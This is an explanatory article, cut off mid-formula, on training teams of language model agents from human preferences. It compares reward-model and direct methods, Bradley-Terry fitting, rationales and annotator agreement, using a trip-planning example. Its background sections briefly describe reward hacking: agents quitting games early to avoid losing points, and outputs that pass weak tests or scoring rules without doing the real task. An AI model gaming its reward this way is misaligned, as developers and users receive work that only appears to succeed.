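# Training teams of language model agents from human preferences: direct methods and reward-model methods compared

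## Agent teams and learning from preferences: the background

A language model agent is a language model that acts over one or more turns, for example by writing text, calling tools or sending messages. Two or more agents whose outputs combine into one result form a team, or multi-agent system. Developers can improve a team through reinforcement learning, in which the agents attempt a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm changes the models to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can score some tasks, for example by counting how many tests a piece of software passes, but no program can reliably tell a good holiday plan from a dull one, so developers use people's judgments for tasks like that. Reward-model methods use these judgments to fit a reward model, a network that learns to score attempts nobody has judged, and then run reinforcement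 learning against its scores. Direct methods train the agents on the judgments without fitting a reward model first.

Companies already run large teams of agents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reports that its Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 sub-agents through 1,500 coordinated steps, and that the later K2.6 can direct 300 through 4,000 (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*). Research on preference training is done at a much smaller scale. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and reward-model methods on the same tasks, using teams of two or three agents, mostly models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

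### Policies, turns and histories

At each turn $t$ of a task, agent $i$ receives a prompt. This is its observation $o_{i,t}$, which shows only part of the situation and may contain errors. The agent responds with an action $a_{i,t}$, such as a paragraph, a function call or a few lines of an itinerary. Everything the agent has received and written so far makes up its local history $h_{i,t}$. At the start this is only the first prompt, and each later turn adds the agent's previous action and the new prompt:

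$$h_{i,t} = (h_{i,t-1},\, a_{i,t-1},\, o_{i,t})$$

The agent's policy $\pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$ gives the probability of each possible action $a_{i,t}$ given the history $h_{i,t}$. For a language model, this is the probability of the output text given the text in its context window. Once all the agents have responded, the system merges their actions into one solution. Users or tools may react to it, and their reaction supplies the prompts for the next turn. This continues until the task is complete or the team reaches a limit of $H$ turns. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt by the whole team.

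In a decentralised team, each agent acts on its local history alone. Write $\mathbf{h}_t$ for the joint history, meaning everything that all the agents have received and written, and $\mathbf{a}_t$ for their actions at turn $t$ taken together. Since no agent's output depends on what the others are writing at that moment, the probability of the joint action is a plain product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

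A centralised team drops this restriction. Either the agents pool their information and each one acts on the joint history, or a single coordinator writes the joint response. Decentralised agents can run in parallel on separate, smaller machines and keep private data where it is, but they may duplicate work or leave a job undone. A coordinator can catch such mistakes, but it has to process a much longer context, which usually requires a larger model.

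Some commercial systems fit this scheme only loosely. The formal model behind the notation, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), fixes the number of agents in advance, but Zhang points out that Kimi's coordinator learns to decide mid-task how many sub-agents to create.

### Two agents plan a trip

Liu and colleagues built a two-agent team on TravelPlanner, a public benchmark of travel requests. A request might be for a five-day trip through two cities on a fixed budget. In their version, each day has seven fields. The logistics agent fills in the current city, transport and accommodation, and the activities agent fills in breakfast, lunch, dinner and one attraction, so a five-day trip needs 15 entries from the first and 20 from the second. A simple program then merges the entries into one itinerary. Neither agent can see what the other writes, so their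 plans can conflict even when each looks fine on its own. For example, the logistics agent might put the travellers on a morning train to the second city on day three, while the activities agent has them eating lunch in the first.

Suppose the team produces two itineraries, A and B, for the same request, and a person picks the one they would rather take. That choice is the label, and together with the two trajectories it forms a preference pair. The label applies to the merged plan as a whole, since the person has expressed no opinion about either agent and may not know that there were two.

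In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, a fixed scoring program rather than people supplied the labels. It rated both itineraries and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Researchers call these oracle labels. Unlike human choices, they are cheap to collect and perfectly consistent.

Agent teams need training because two capable models working side by side do not automatically cooperate. When Liu and colleagues ran two untrained 4-billion-parameter agents in parallel, 66.2% of the merged trips met the benchmark's commonsense constraints, against 71.3% for a single untrained model of roughly the team's combined size. The gap was far wider on a function-calling task, at 12.8% against 47.5%. Letting the agents discuss the task first slightly lowered the team's scores on both tasks. These are small models, and larger ones may well coordinate better without training.

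### Why use preferences at all

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how good a piece of behaviour was. Traditionally a designer writes the rule that produces this number, but for many tasks nobody knows what the rule should be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is far from clear which one.

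Even when a task has a scoring rule, the rule may leave out most of what matters. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, two agents summarise a Reddit post, one briefly and one at length. The scoring program rates the pair on their relative length, their relative number of distinct words, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of transition words. It doesn't compare either summary with the post, so two summaries about something else could get full marks if they met these criteria.

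The trip-planning score has a different problem, which is how to combine its parts. It gives a weight of 0.57 to the quality of the itinerary, 0.14 to the contributions of both agents and 0.08 to coverage of the required fields. It adds a bonus of 0.10 when both agents meet every requirement, and deducts 0.05 or 0.10 for faults such as conflicting entries. Somebody had to choose each of these numbers, and no fact about travel determines whether quality should count for 0.57 or 0.40. The score also doesn't measure whether the days feel rushed.

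Mistakes in such rules matter because training searches for whatever behaviour the rule rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that a reward given only for full success gives the agent too little to learn from, so designers add partial rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies success. The agent may then pursue the partial rewards for their own sake, which is called reward hacking. The survey's examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

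A person who chooses between itineraries A and B makes all these trade-offs at once, without having to state them. Choosing is also less work than writing an ideal plan for the agents to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose the right one.

### Where automatic checks have taken over

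Training relies less on preferences than it did a few years ago. Zhang describes a progression in the training of single models from human preferences to preferences given by AI judges, and then to verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known truth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where this is possible: mathematics (through symbolic checkers and proof assistants), code (through unit tests), formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games that end in a win or a loss. Without a learned reward model, the agent has no reward-model errors to exploit, but it can still find a wrong answer that passes the check, such as code that satisfies a weak set of tests.

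*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for pre-trained models, recommends making a task verifiable whenever possible. It acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be verified and that learned reward models are worth using there.

A program can check only part of the trip plan. It can confirm that the total stays under budget and that every lunch is in the right city, but not that anyone would enjoy the holiday. The case for using preferences is therefore strongest for the part a program can't check. It is weaker than it was in 2022 for tasks such as coding, where a test suite may already do better than a panel of judges.

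### From choices to rewards: the Bradley-Terry formula

A label of "A is better" is not yet a reward. Most preference methods connect the two through a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which takes for granted that a single scale of quality lies behind people's choices. Let $R(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ be the reward for the team's joint action at turn $t$. The probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is then

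$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(\mathbf{h}^A_t, \mathbf{a}^A_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(\mathbf{h}^B_t, \mathbf{a}^B_t)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose each itinerary took two turns, a first draft and a revision after the traveller's comments. Itinerary A earned rewards of 1.1 and 0.7, which sum to 1.8. Itinerary B earned 0.4 and 0.6, which sum to 1.0. The difference is 0.8, and

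$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}} \approx 0.69$$

About seven people in ten would choose A. The probability would be 0.5 if the sums were equal and about 0.95 if A's sum were 3 higher. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training reverses this calculation. Only the choices are known, so the algorithm searches for rewards that make them probable by minimising $-\log P$ of the observed choice, summed over all pairs. The rewards above give a loss of 0.37 if the person picked A and 1.17 if the person picked B. In the second case, the algorithm will bring the two sums closer together and eventually make B's sum higher than A's.

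The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums of rewards. Adding 5 to both sums leaves the probability at 0.69, so comparisons cannot show whether a plan is good in absolute terms. The formula also ignores how each sum is divided among turns. Rewards of 0.2 and 1.6 for itinerary A would give the same probability as 1.1 and 0.7, so a single label cannot show which turn, let alone which agent, made A the better plan. Christiano and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem because the video clips they asked people to compare lasted only one to two seconds, whereas Liu and colleagues apply the formula to a team's entire trajectories.

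### The shared objective and three ways to reach it

Given some reward, the obvious aim would be to make its expected value as large as possible. In practice trainers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \;-\; \eta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

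Here $\tau$ is a trajectory drawn from the current team, and $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities of all its joint actions. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence.

Suppose training has made itinerary A about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The logarithm of this ratio is 2. With $\eta = 0.1$, the value Liu and colleagues used throughout their main experiments, the penalty is 0.2, which reduces the itinerary's reward from 1.8 to 1.6. In a decentralised team, the log-ratio is a sum with one term per agent, so if only the activities agent has changed, the penalty comes only from that agent's drift.

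*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for outputs similar to those that people judged, so the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to them. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

There are three main ways to pursue this objective from preference pairs:

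- **Two-stage training** fits a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, freezes it, and then improves the agents by reinforcement learning on fresh attempts that the model scores.
- **Direct policy training** skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy under the objective determines the reward, up to a constant that cancels when one compares two answers to the same request. The trainer can therefore put the policy's own log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the policy until it predicts the choices.
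- **Direct value learning** fits a Q-function to the pairs. This is an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation, and the policy then favours the actions with high estimates.

In theory, the first two methods have the same objective. They can still produce different results because the reward-model method learns from new attempts during its second stage, while the direct method learns only from the preference pairs it has, and neither fits its data perfectly.

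### A short history

Two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Direct methods appeared soon after. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) cites work from 2012 and 2013 that learned policies directly from preferences, and other work that learned reward functions. Christiano and colleagues applied reward-model methods to deep neural networks in 2017. Their system learned Atari games and simulated robot movements while people judged less than 1% of its behaviour, and about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, made it a standard step in building chat assistants. Direct preference optimization (DPO) revived direct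 methods in 2023 and removed the reinforcement learning stage. Work on teams followed. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues published a method for learning rewards from preferences over a team's joint behaviour. In 2025 Kou and colleagues adapted DPO to several agents, and Bui and colleagues presented O-MAPL, a direct value method. Little of this work on teams dealt with language models, whose agents choose among vastly more possible actions. In 2026 Liu and colleagues ran both a two-stage method and a direct policy method on the same language model teams.

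## What ratings, comparisons and rationales tell the trainer

A traveller who has read itineraries A and B from the trip-planning example could give B a score of 3 out of 5, pick A over B, or pick A and add a reason: "A is better because B's hotel is in the wrong city." Only the written reason points to one of the two agents, the logistics agent, which chose the hotel.

An answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, so a choice between A and B carries at most one bit and a score out of 5 at most 2.3. Identifying the faulty entry among the 35 in itinerary B can take 5.1 bits, more than either answer provides. A written reason can carry more information, but it is much harder to turn into a number that a training algorithm can use.

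### Ratings

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings, comparisons and rationales for the same pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and wrote down why.

A rating is meaningful on its own. On the helpfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 4, a 4 means perfectly helpful, a 3 mostly helpful and a 0 not helpful. A developer can use the ratings to discard every weak itinerary without comparing each one with another plan. But the annotator has to apply the scale consistently with nothing to compare against. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that absolute judgments usually depend on some baseline behaviour the person has in mind. A plan that earned a 3 early in training might earn a 2 once the annotator has seen the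 agents do better.

The simplest way to train on ratings is regression, in which a reward model predicts the score and training minimises the squared error. If the model predicts 2.2 for an itinerary that the traveller rated 3, the loss is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. A trainer can also reduce each rating to a good or bad label. A reward model can then learn to classify trajectories as good or bad, and some direct methods train a policy on these unpaired labels.

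The remaining option is to make a preference pair from two ratings. If plan A got a 4 and plan B a 3, A is the preferred plan. This discards the size of the gap and yields no pair when the scores are equal. Even so, annotators in the HelpSteer2 data consistently favoured one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. In early experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that pairs made from ratings trained Bradley-Terry reward models less well than pairs collected as comparisons. They suspect that people apply different expectations when they rate answers one at a time.

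*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) checks for this problem simply, by converting a pair's ratings into a ranking and comparing it with a direct ranking of the same pair. The paper calls agreement between the two rankings "feedback consistency". The HelpSteer2 judgments mostly pass a similar test. The gap between two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the stated preference.

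Liu and colleagues also made their pairs from absolute scores, which their scoring program assigned, and discarded ties. They then kept only the pairs whose winners had scored highest. Picking the winner of each pair doesn't produce the scores needed for that step, so anyone who repeats the method with human comparisons also needs ratings or another way to select pairs.

### Comparisons

Comparisons are easier to give than ratings because annotators can judge each plan against the other. The designer still has to decide how to handle close calls. Some systems let annotators mark a pair as tied or incomparable. These systems treat a tie as a preference probability of 0.5 and drop incomparable pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues didn't allow ties because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. Annotators could refuse to choose only when both answers were too poor for a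 meaningful comparison.

They also asked how much better the winner was, on a scale from 1 (slightly) to 3 (much). Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, and let $m$ be the stated strength. They tried three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

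Suppose the model scores itinerary A 0.8 higher than B, and the traveller called A "better", which is a strength of 2. The regular loss is 0.37, the margin loss 1.46 and the scaled loss 0.74. The margin loss pushes the model to score A more than two points above B, while the scaled loss only doubles this pair's weight.

RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers on 2,985 tasks. Models trained on comparisons scored 91.5% with either the regular or the margin loss, and 92.7% with the scaled loss. A model trained by regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, so the choice between ratings and comparisons mattered little once the comparison training made good use of the strength of preference. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons with the scaled loss scored higher than either alone, at 93.7%.

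As the Bradley-Terry formula implies, comparisons provide no common scale across tasks. The scores of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a score of −5 can't be interpreted without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. This does little harm when training compares attempts at the same trip, but it means the score can't be used to decide whether a plan is good enough to send to the customer.

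The small amount of information per label creates another risk. If the preferred itineraries also happen to be longer, a reward model can fit the labels equally well using length or quality. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Tien and others (2023), who found that reward models trained on pairwise comparisons are prone to this confusion.

### How far annotators agree

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was only 0.489 for the raw comparisons, including the strength of each preference.

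They then cleaned the data by keeping the three annotations closest to each other for each task and dropping the 10% of tasks where even these differed by more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878. They compared this with the 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings and concluded that the comparisons were reliable.

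The cleaned comparisons may well be reliable, but these figures don't show that people compare more consistently than they rate, because each cleaning step removes disagreement by design. The 0.791 for ratings was also calculated after a similar selection, which kept only the three closest annotations.

People can also disagree without making careless mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 69% of people would prefer itinerary A in the earlier worked example, so two people drawn at random would make the same choice with probability $0.69^2 + 0.31^2 \approx 0.57$. A split vote is evidence that two plans are close in quality, and a trainer who deletes such pairs to remove errors also loses that evidence.

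*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark in which people read an emotional-support conversation of several turns and choose between two possible next replies. Human raters agreed with each other on 79.5% of comparisons. This raw percentage does not correct for chance agreement, so it cannot be compared with the kappas above. The human raters' kappa, which is of a slightly different type from those above, was 0.673.

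### Teaching a reward model to give reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one, instead of outputting only a score. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its verdict matches the human label. With only two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time, and when a guess is right, training reinforces whatever critique came before it.

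Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often good verdicts rest on poor reasons. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into points, and a second language model checked which points appeared among the tested model's reasons. Rationale consistency is the share of the experts' points that those reasons matched. Each reason could match at most one point, so a vague remark could not match everything.

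In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred answer B and gave four reasons, including that answer A left out the product's name and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3's rationale included three of the experts' four reasons, but o3-mini's included none. It cited B's emojis and "Under 100 Characters" label without checking the length of A's adverts. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

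Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained reward models with a reward that multiplies a verdict score by average precision. The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Average precision is higher when reasons that match the experts' come early in the model's list. Suppose the traveller gave two reasons for preferring A, and the model lists three, of which the first and third match. Precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average over the traveller's two reasons is 0.83. The reward is then 0.83 if the model's verdict is correct and zero if it is wrong. The researchers report scores of 87.1% and 82.0% on two reward-model benchmarks, 3% and 7% better than training on verdicts alone.

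*HelpSteer2-Preference* had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on the same pairs, one to write the human justification and then the verdict, and the other to output only the verdict. The first scored 88.1% on RewardBench and the second 90.0%. They caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that annotators wrote the justifications in free form.

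In the 2024 experiment, models learned to imitate the reasons annotators wrote, while in the 2026 experiment, models wrote their own critiques and received a reward for agreeing with the annotators' points. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on the same two base models, using 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques from HelpSteer3.

Their own method extends the critiques to the pairs that lack them. One component learns from the human critiques to write a checklist of points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If the numbers of points with each mark are $m$, $u$ and $e$, the critique's quality is

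$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique of the two itineraries that gets two points right, omits one and misstates one scores $4/7 \approx 0.57$. The score adds to the reward only if the critique's verdict is correct. When every critique the model has sampled for a pair reaches the wrong verdict, the model tries again with access to the checklist and the marks, but not the right answer.

The table gives average scores over seven reward-model benchmarks, as Li and colleagues report them.

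| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward for verdicts and rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Reward for verdicts and a learned critique score | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation did worst of all the training methods on both models, which fits the 2024 result. It also had the fewest pairs to learn from, so the table alone cannot show that the method itself caused the poor results. The rationale-consistency method also had less data, because it can only use pairs that come with a human explanation, but it roughly matched verdict-only training with a fifth of the data.

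The learned critique score, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), did not have this disadvantage. The method trains an extra model on the human critiques to predict a single quality score, then applies it to pairs without critiques. In Li and colleagues' test, it gained almost nothing over verdicts alone, which suggests that human reasons add little when the training method reduces them to a poor signal.

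Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of the human critiques better than the table does. They kept all 60,000 pairs and labels fixed and varied the number of human critiques from 0 to 12,000. Benchmark performance and critique quality both improved as the number grew. When they removed the critique score from the reward but kept the extra attempts, Gemma3-12B did worse on six of the seven benchmarks, and the share of its correct verdicts that rested on unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%.

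Better critiques also led to a better chat model. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 15.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, before reinforcement learning. Afterward it scored 19.2 with a reward model trained on verdicts alone and 21.4 with the EnGRICH reward model. Much of this research relied on other language models, for example to turn the human critiques into reference checklists and to grade critique quality, so the results partly reflect those models' judgment.

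### Adding reasons to direct training

A direct method has no reward model to write critiques, but the policy itself can learn to explain the preference. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, start from the chain rule of probability. The probability of seeing both a preference and its rationale $r$ is the probability of the preference times the probability of the rationale given that preference. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and so into a loss with two terms:

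$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) \;-\; \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the policy for giving high probability to the written reason when asked why $y_w$ is better.

One study trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without rationales, using up to 12,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, and had GPT-4o judge the results. On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time. Training with rationales reached that win rate with 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%. In head-to-head comparisons, the models trained with rationales beat the DPO models more than 60% of the time on both datasets.

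The content of the rationales mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each belonged to a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the correct rationales. A model trained on rationales rewritten to mean the opposite won 10%.

These results are limited evidence about human reasons, because a language model wrote the rationales. In the main experiments, it was the same model that Just and colleagues then trained, so the gain came without any new information from people. Some of the gain may also come from length, since the rationale-trained model's answers were less than a fifth as long on one dataset.

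Just and colleagues found that general reasons, such as clarity or directness, helped their models learn faster than detailed ones did. For a team, though, a reason like "B's hotel is in the wrong city" is useful because it is detailed. The method also assumes that the model being trained can read both answers in full, but in a decentralised team the activities agent never sees the hotel entry. Training it to explain the hotel error would therefore teach it little about its own work.

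### Using a reason to find the fault

A trainer can also use a rationale only to locate the fault. The remark about the hotel refers to one field, which belongs to the logistics agent, and the system that merged the entries has a record of which turn it came from. The trainer could then attribute the loss to that entry instead of spreading it over all 35.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a related technique from image-based tasks. Guan and others (2021) asked people to mark which parts of the picture had decided their preference. They then randomly altered the unmarked parts and assumed the preference would stay the same, which gave them more training pairs without more labelling. In the trip example, the traveller's complaint was about the hotel, so a trainer could swap the dinners in itinerary B for other restaurants of the same standard and keep the label "A is better", but this is safe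 only if the traveller mentioned everything that mattered.

Some faults can't be attributed to one agent, such as the earlier clash between the train and lunch on day three. The train and the restaurant are both reasonable choices. Either agent could fix the clash, and you can't tell from the written reason which one should. Written reasons therefore help most when one entry is wrong by itself, and less with failures of coordination, which are often why the agents are trained together.

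### Judging the trip, the turn or the agent

A trainer could ask for judgments of smaller units instead of asking for reasons. A label for a whole trajectory takes the least effort to collect but is the hardest to learn from. Kaufmann and colleagues note that finer judgments make it easier to work out what deserves credit but are often tedious to give. With two agents and two turns, rating each agent at each turn would take four judgments per itinerary instead of one. Nobody could give separate ratings for every agent at every step in a team with hundreds of agents and thousands of steps.

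Annotators who judge smaller units may still have to read just as much. To judge the lunch that the activities agent planned for day three, an annotator has to know where the train goes, and so has to read the logistics agent's half of the plan too. Judgments of single turns can also mislead. People who mark progress at points along a trajectory may favour short-term actions that are easy to judge and so fail to convey what they want in the long run, according to researchers whom Kaufmann and colleagues cite. For example, a first draft that asks the traveller a useful question might look worse than one that fills in every field, but lead to a better trip.

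One compromise is to have the annotator read the whole attempt once and answer several questions about single steps. Another is to ask for a ranking of several plans. Ranking four itineraries for the same request yields six preference pairs, and the annotator reads four plans instead of the twelve needed for six separate comparisons. But the six labels are not independent. Four plans can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the ranking carries at most 4.6 bits.

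Annotators who give reasons have to write as well as read. Li and colleagues say good human critiques are expensive to collect, so they wanted to use 12,000 of them for 60,000 pairs. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that splitting reasons into separate points adds no burden for annotators who already write them, and that giving a reason makes people judge more carefully. Both can be right if the main expense is writing a reason at all.

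### Human judgments of agents' work

The human-labelled datasets behind these results contain answers by individual models, not teams. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has 7,118 pairs, and its creators believed it was the first open general-purpose dataset with human-written preference justifications. HelpSteer3 covers general conversation, code, science and several languages. Neither records which agent wrote what, so neither can show whether written justifications help to divide blame within a team.

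*HEART* comes closer to multi-step work. It has 300 conversation histories, about 42,000 pairwise comparisons, and written justifications from its human judges. But the judges compared only pairs of next replies rather than complete conversations, and the benchmark is meant for evaluating models rather than training them.

Liu and colleagues describe standard preference datasets for multi-agent collaboration as "very limited". They point out that existing datasets are hard to adapt by splitting each answer between imaginary agents, because many tasks don't divide in a meaningful way. Even when a task does divide, agents that each see only their own part may be unable to produce an answer as good as the one in the data. They therefore generated their preference pairs from the team they were training. If human annotators replaced the scoring program, they would have to judge new trajectories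 for each new team, and again as the team improved.

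## Two-stage training: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

In two-stage training, the agents can learn from far more attempts than people judge. In their trip-planning experiments, Liu and colleagues collected 20 labelled pairs in each round of training, while a single update of the agents used 32 new, unlabelled itineraries.

### The steps in order

Their method, MARLHF (multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback), repeats the same round several times:

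1. The team attempts a request, and a second team, the comparator, attempts the same one. In the first round, the team makes both attempts itself.
2. An annotator picks the better trajectory. The trainer discards ties, continues until there are 20 labelled pairs, and keeps the four with the best winners.
3. The trainer fits the reward model to the pairs.
4. The trainer freezes the reward model.
5. The agents make four new attempts at each of several requests, and the reward model scores them.
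6. Each agent's policy changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Steps 5 and 6 repeat before the next round begins.

The comparator can be an earlier version of the team or a different model. In the standard set-up for decentralised teams, the comparator is the current team itself, so the two itineraries differ only because the models' word choice is partly random.

Several rounds are useful because untrained agents rarely cooperate, so the first batch of pairs may contain few examples of good teamwork. The agents produce better examples as they improve. The reward model carries over from round to round and keeps learning from older pairs, but each round multiplies a pair's weight by 0.8, so a pair from three rounds ago counts about half as much as a new one.

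### Fitting the reward model

The reward model $\tilde R_\psi(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ takes the joint history and the team's action at turn $t$ as input and outputs one number for that action. The team stays decentralised because the trainer, which has a record of both agents' text, needs the reward model only during training. The logistics agent can still work without seeing the restaurants.

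Write $w$ for the winning trajectory of a pair and $l$ for the losing one. The loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the sums of predicted rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)\right], \qquad \Delta = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[\tilde R_\psi(\mathbf{h}^w_t, \mathbf{a}^w_t) - \tilde R_\psi(\mathbf{h}^l_t, \mathbf{a}^l_t)\right]$$

Differentiating the loss for one pair shows how hard it pushes on each prediction:

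$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}}{\partial \tilde R_\psi(\mathbf{h}^w_t, \mathbf{a}^w_t)} = -\sigma(-\Delta) \quad \text{for every turn } t$$

If the model scores the winner 0.8 above the loser, the push is 0.31. If the gap is 3, the push is 0.05, so training concentrates on the pairs the model predicts badly.

Training pushes the reward for every turn of the winning trajectory up and the reward for every turn of the losing one down, all with equal strength. The reward model can therefore learn which turn mattered only by comparing across pairs. If similar first drafts appear in both winning and losing trajectories, the pushes on their reward roughly cancel, while the reward for a kind of revision that appears mostly in winning trajectories keeps rising.

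### One update of the agents

Suppose the reward model is now frozen and the team produces four itineraries for one request. The model scores them 1.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.4, adding up its rewards over all turns. MARLHF compares each itinerary with the others in its group. If $S_g$ is the score of itinerary $g$ and $G$ is the number of itineraries, the group-relative advantage is

$$\tilde A^{(g)} = S_g - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g'=1}^{G} S_{g'}$$

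The mean here is 1.2, so the advantages are 0.6, −0.2, −0.6 and 0.2.

Subtracting the mean also removes any constant shared by the four itineraries' scores, which matters because scores learned from comparisons are not on a common scale across trips.

The mean includes each itinerary's own score, which pulls the mean towards that score and makes the itinerary's advantage too small. Multiplying the advantage by $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3, corrects this exactly. The first itinerary's advantage becomes 0.8, which is its score of 1.8 minus 1.0, the average of the other three.

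The last ingredient is the KL penalty. Subtracting it from the corrected advantage gives each itinerary a weight:

$$w_g = \frac{G}{G-1}\tilde A^{(g)} - \eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_g)}$$

The table completes the example with $\eta = 0.1$ and invented log-ratios.

| Itinerary | Score | Advantage | After correction | Log-ratio | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
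| 2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.27 | 1.0 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.80 | −1.0 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The penalty can also favour an itinerary. Itinerary 3 has become less likely than it was under the reference policy, so the penalty reduces how strongly training lowers its probability.

The policy loss multiplies each weight by the log-probability of its itinerary:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \text{sg}[w_g]\,\log\pi_\theta(\tau_g)\right]$$

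The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the weight as a fixed number. Minimising the loss raises the probability of itineraries 1 and 4 and lowers that of 2 and 3.

In a decentralised team, the log-probability of an itinerary is a sum of terms, one for each agent at each turn. Only agent $i$'s own terms depend on its parameters $\theta_i$, so its gradient is

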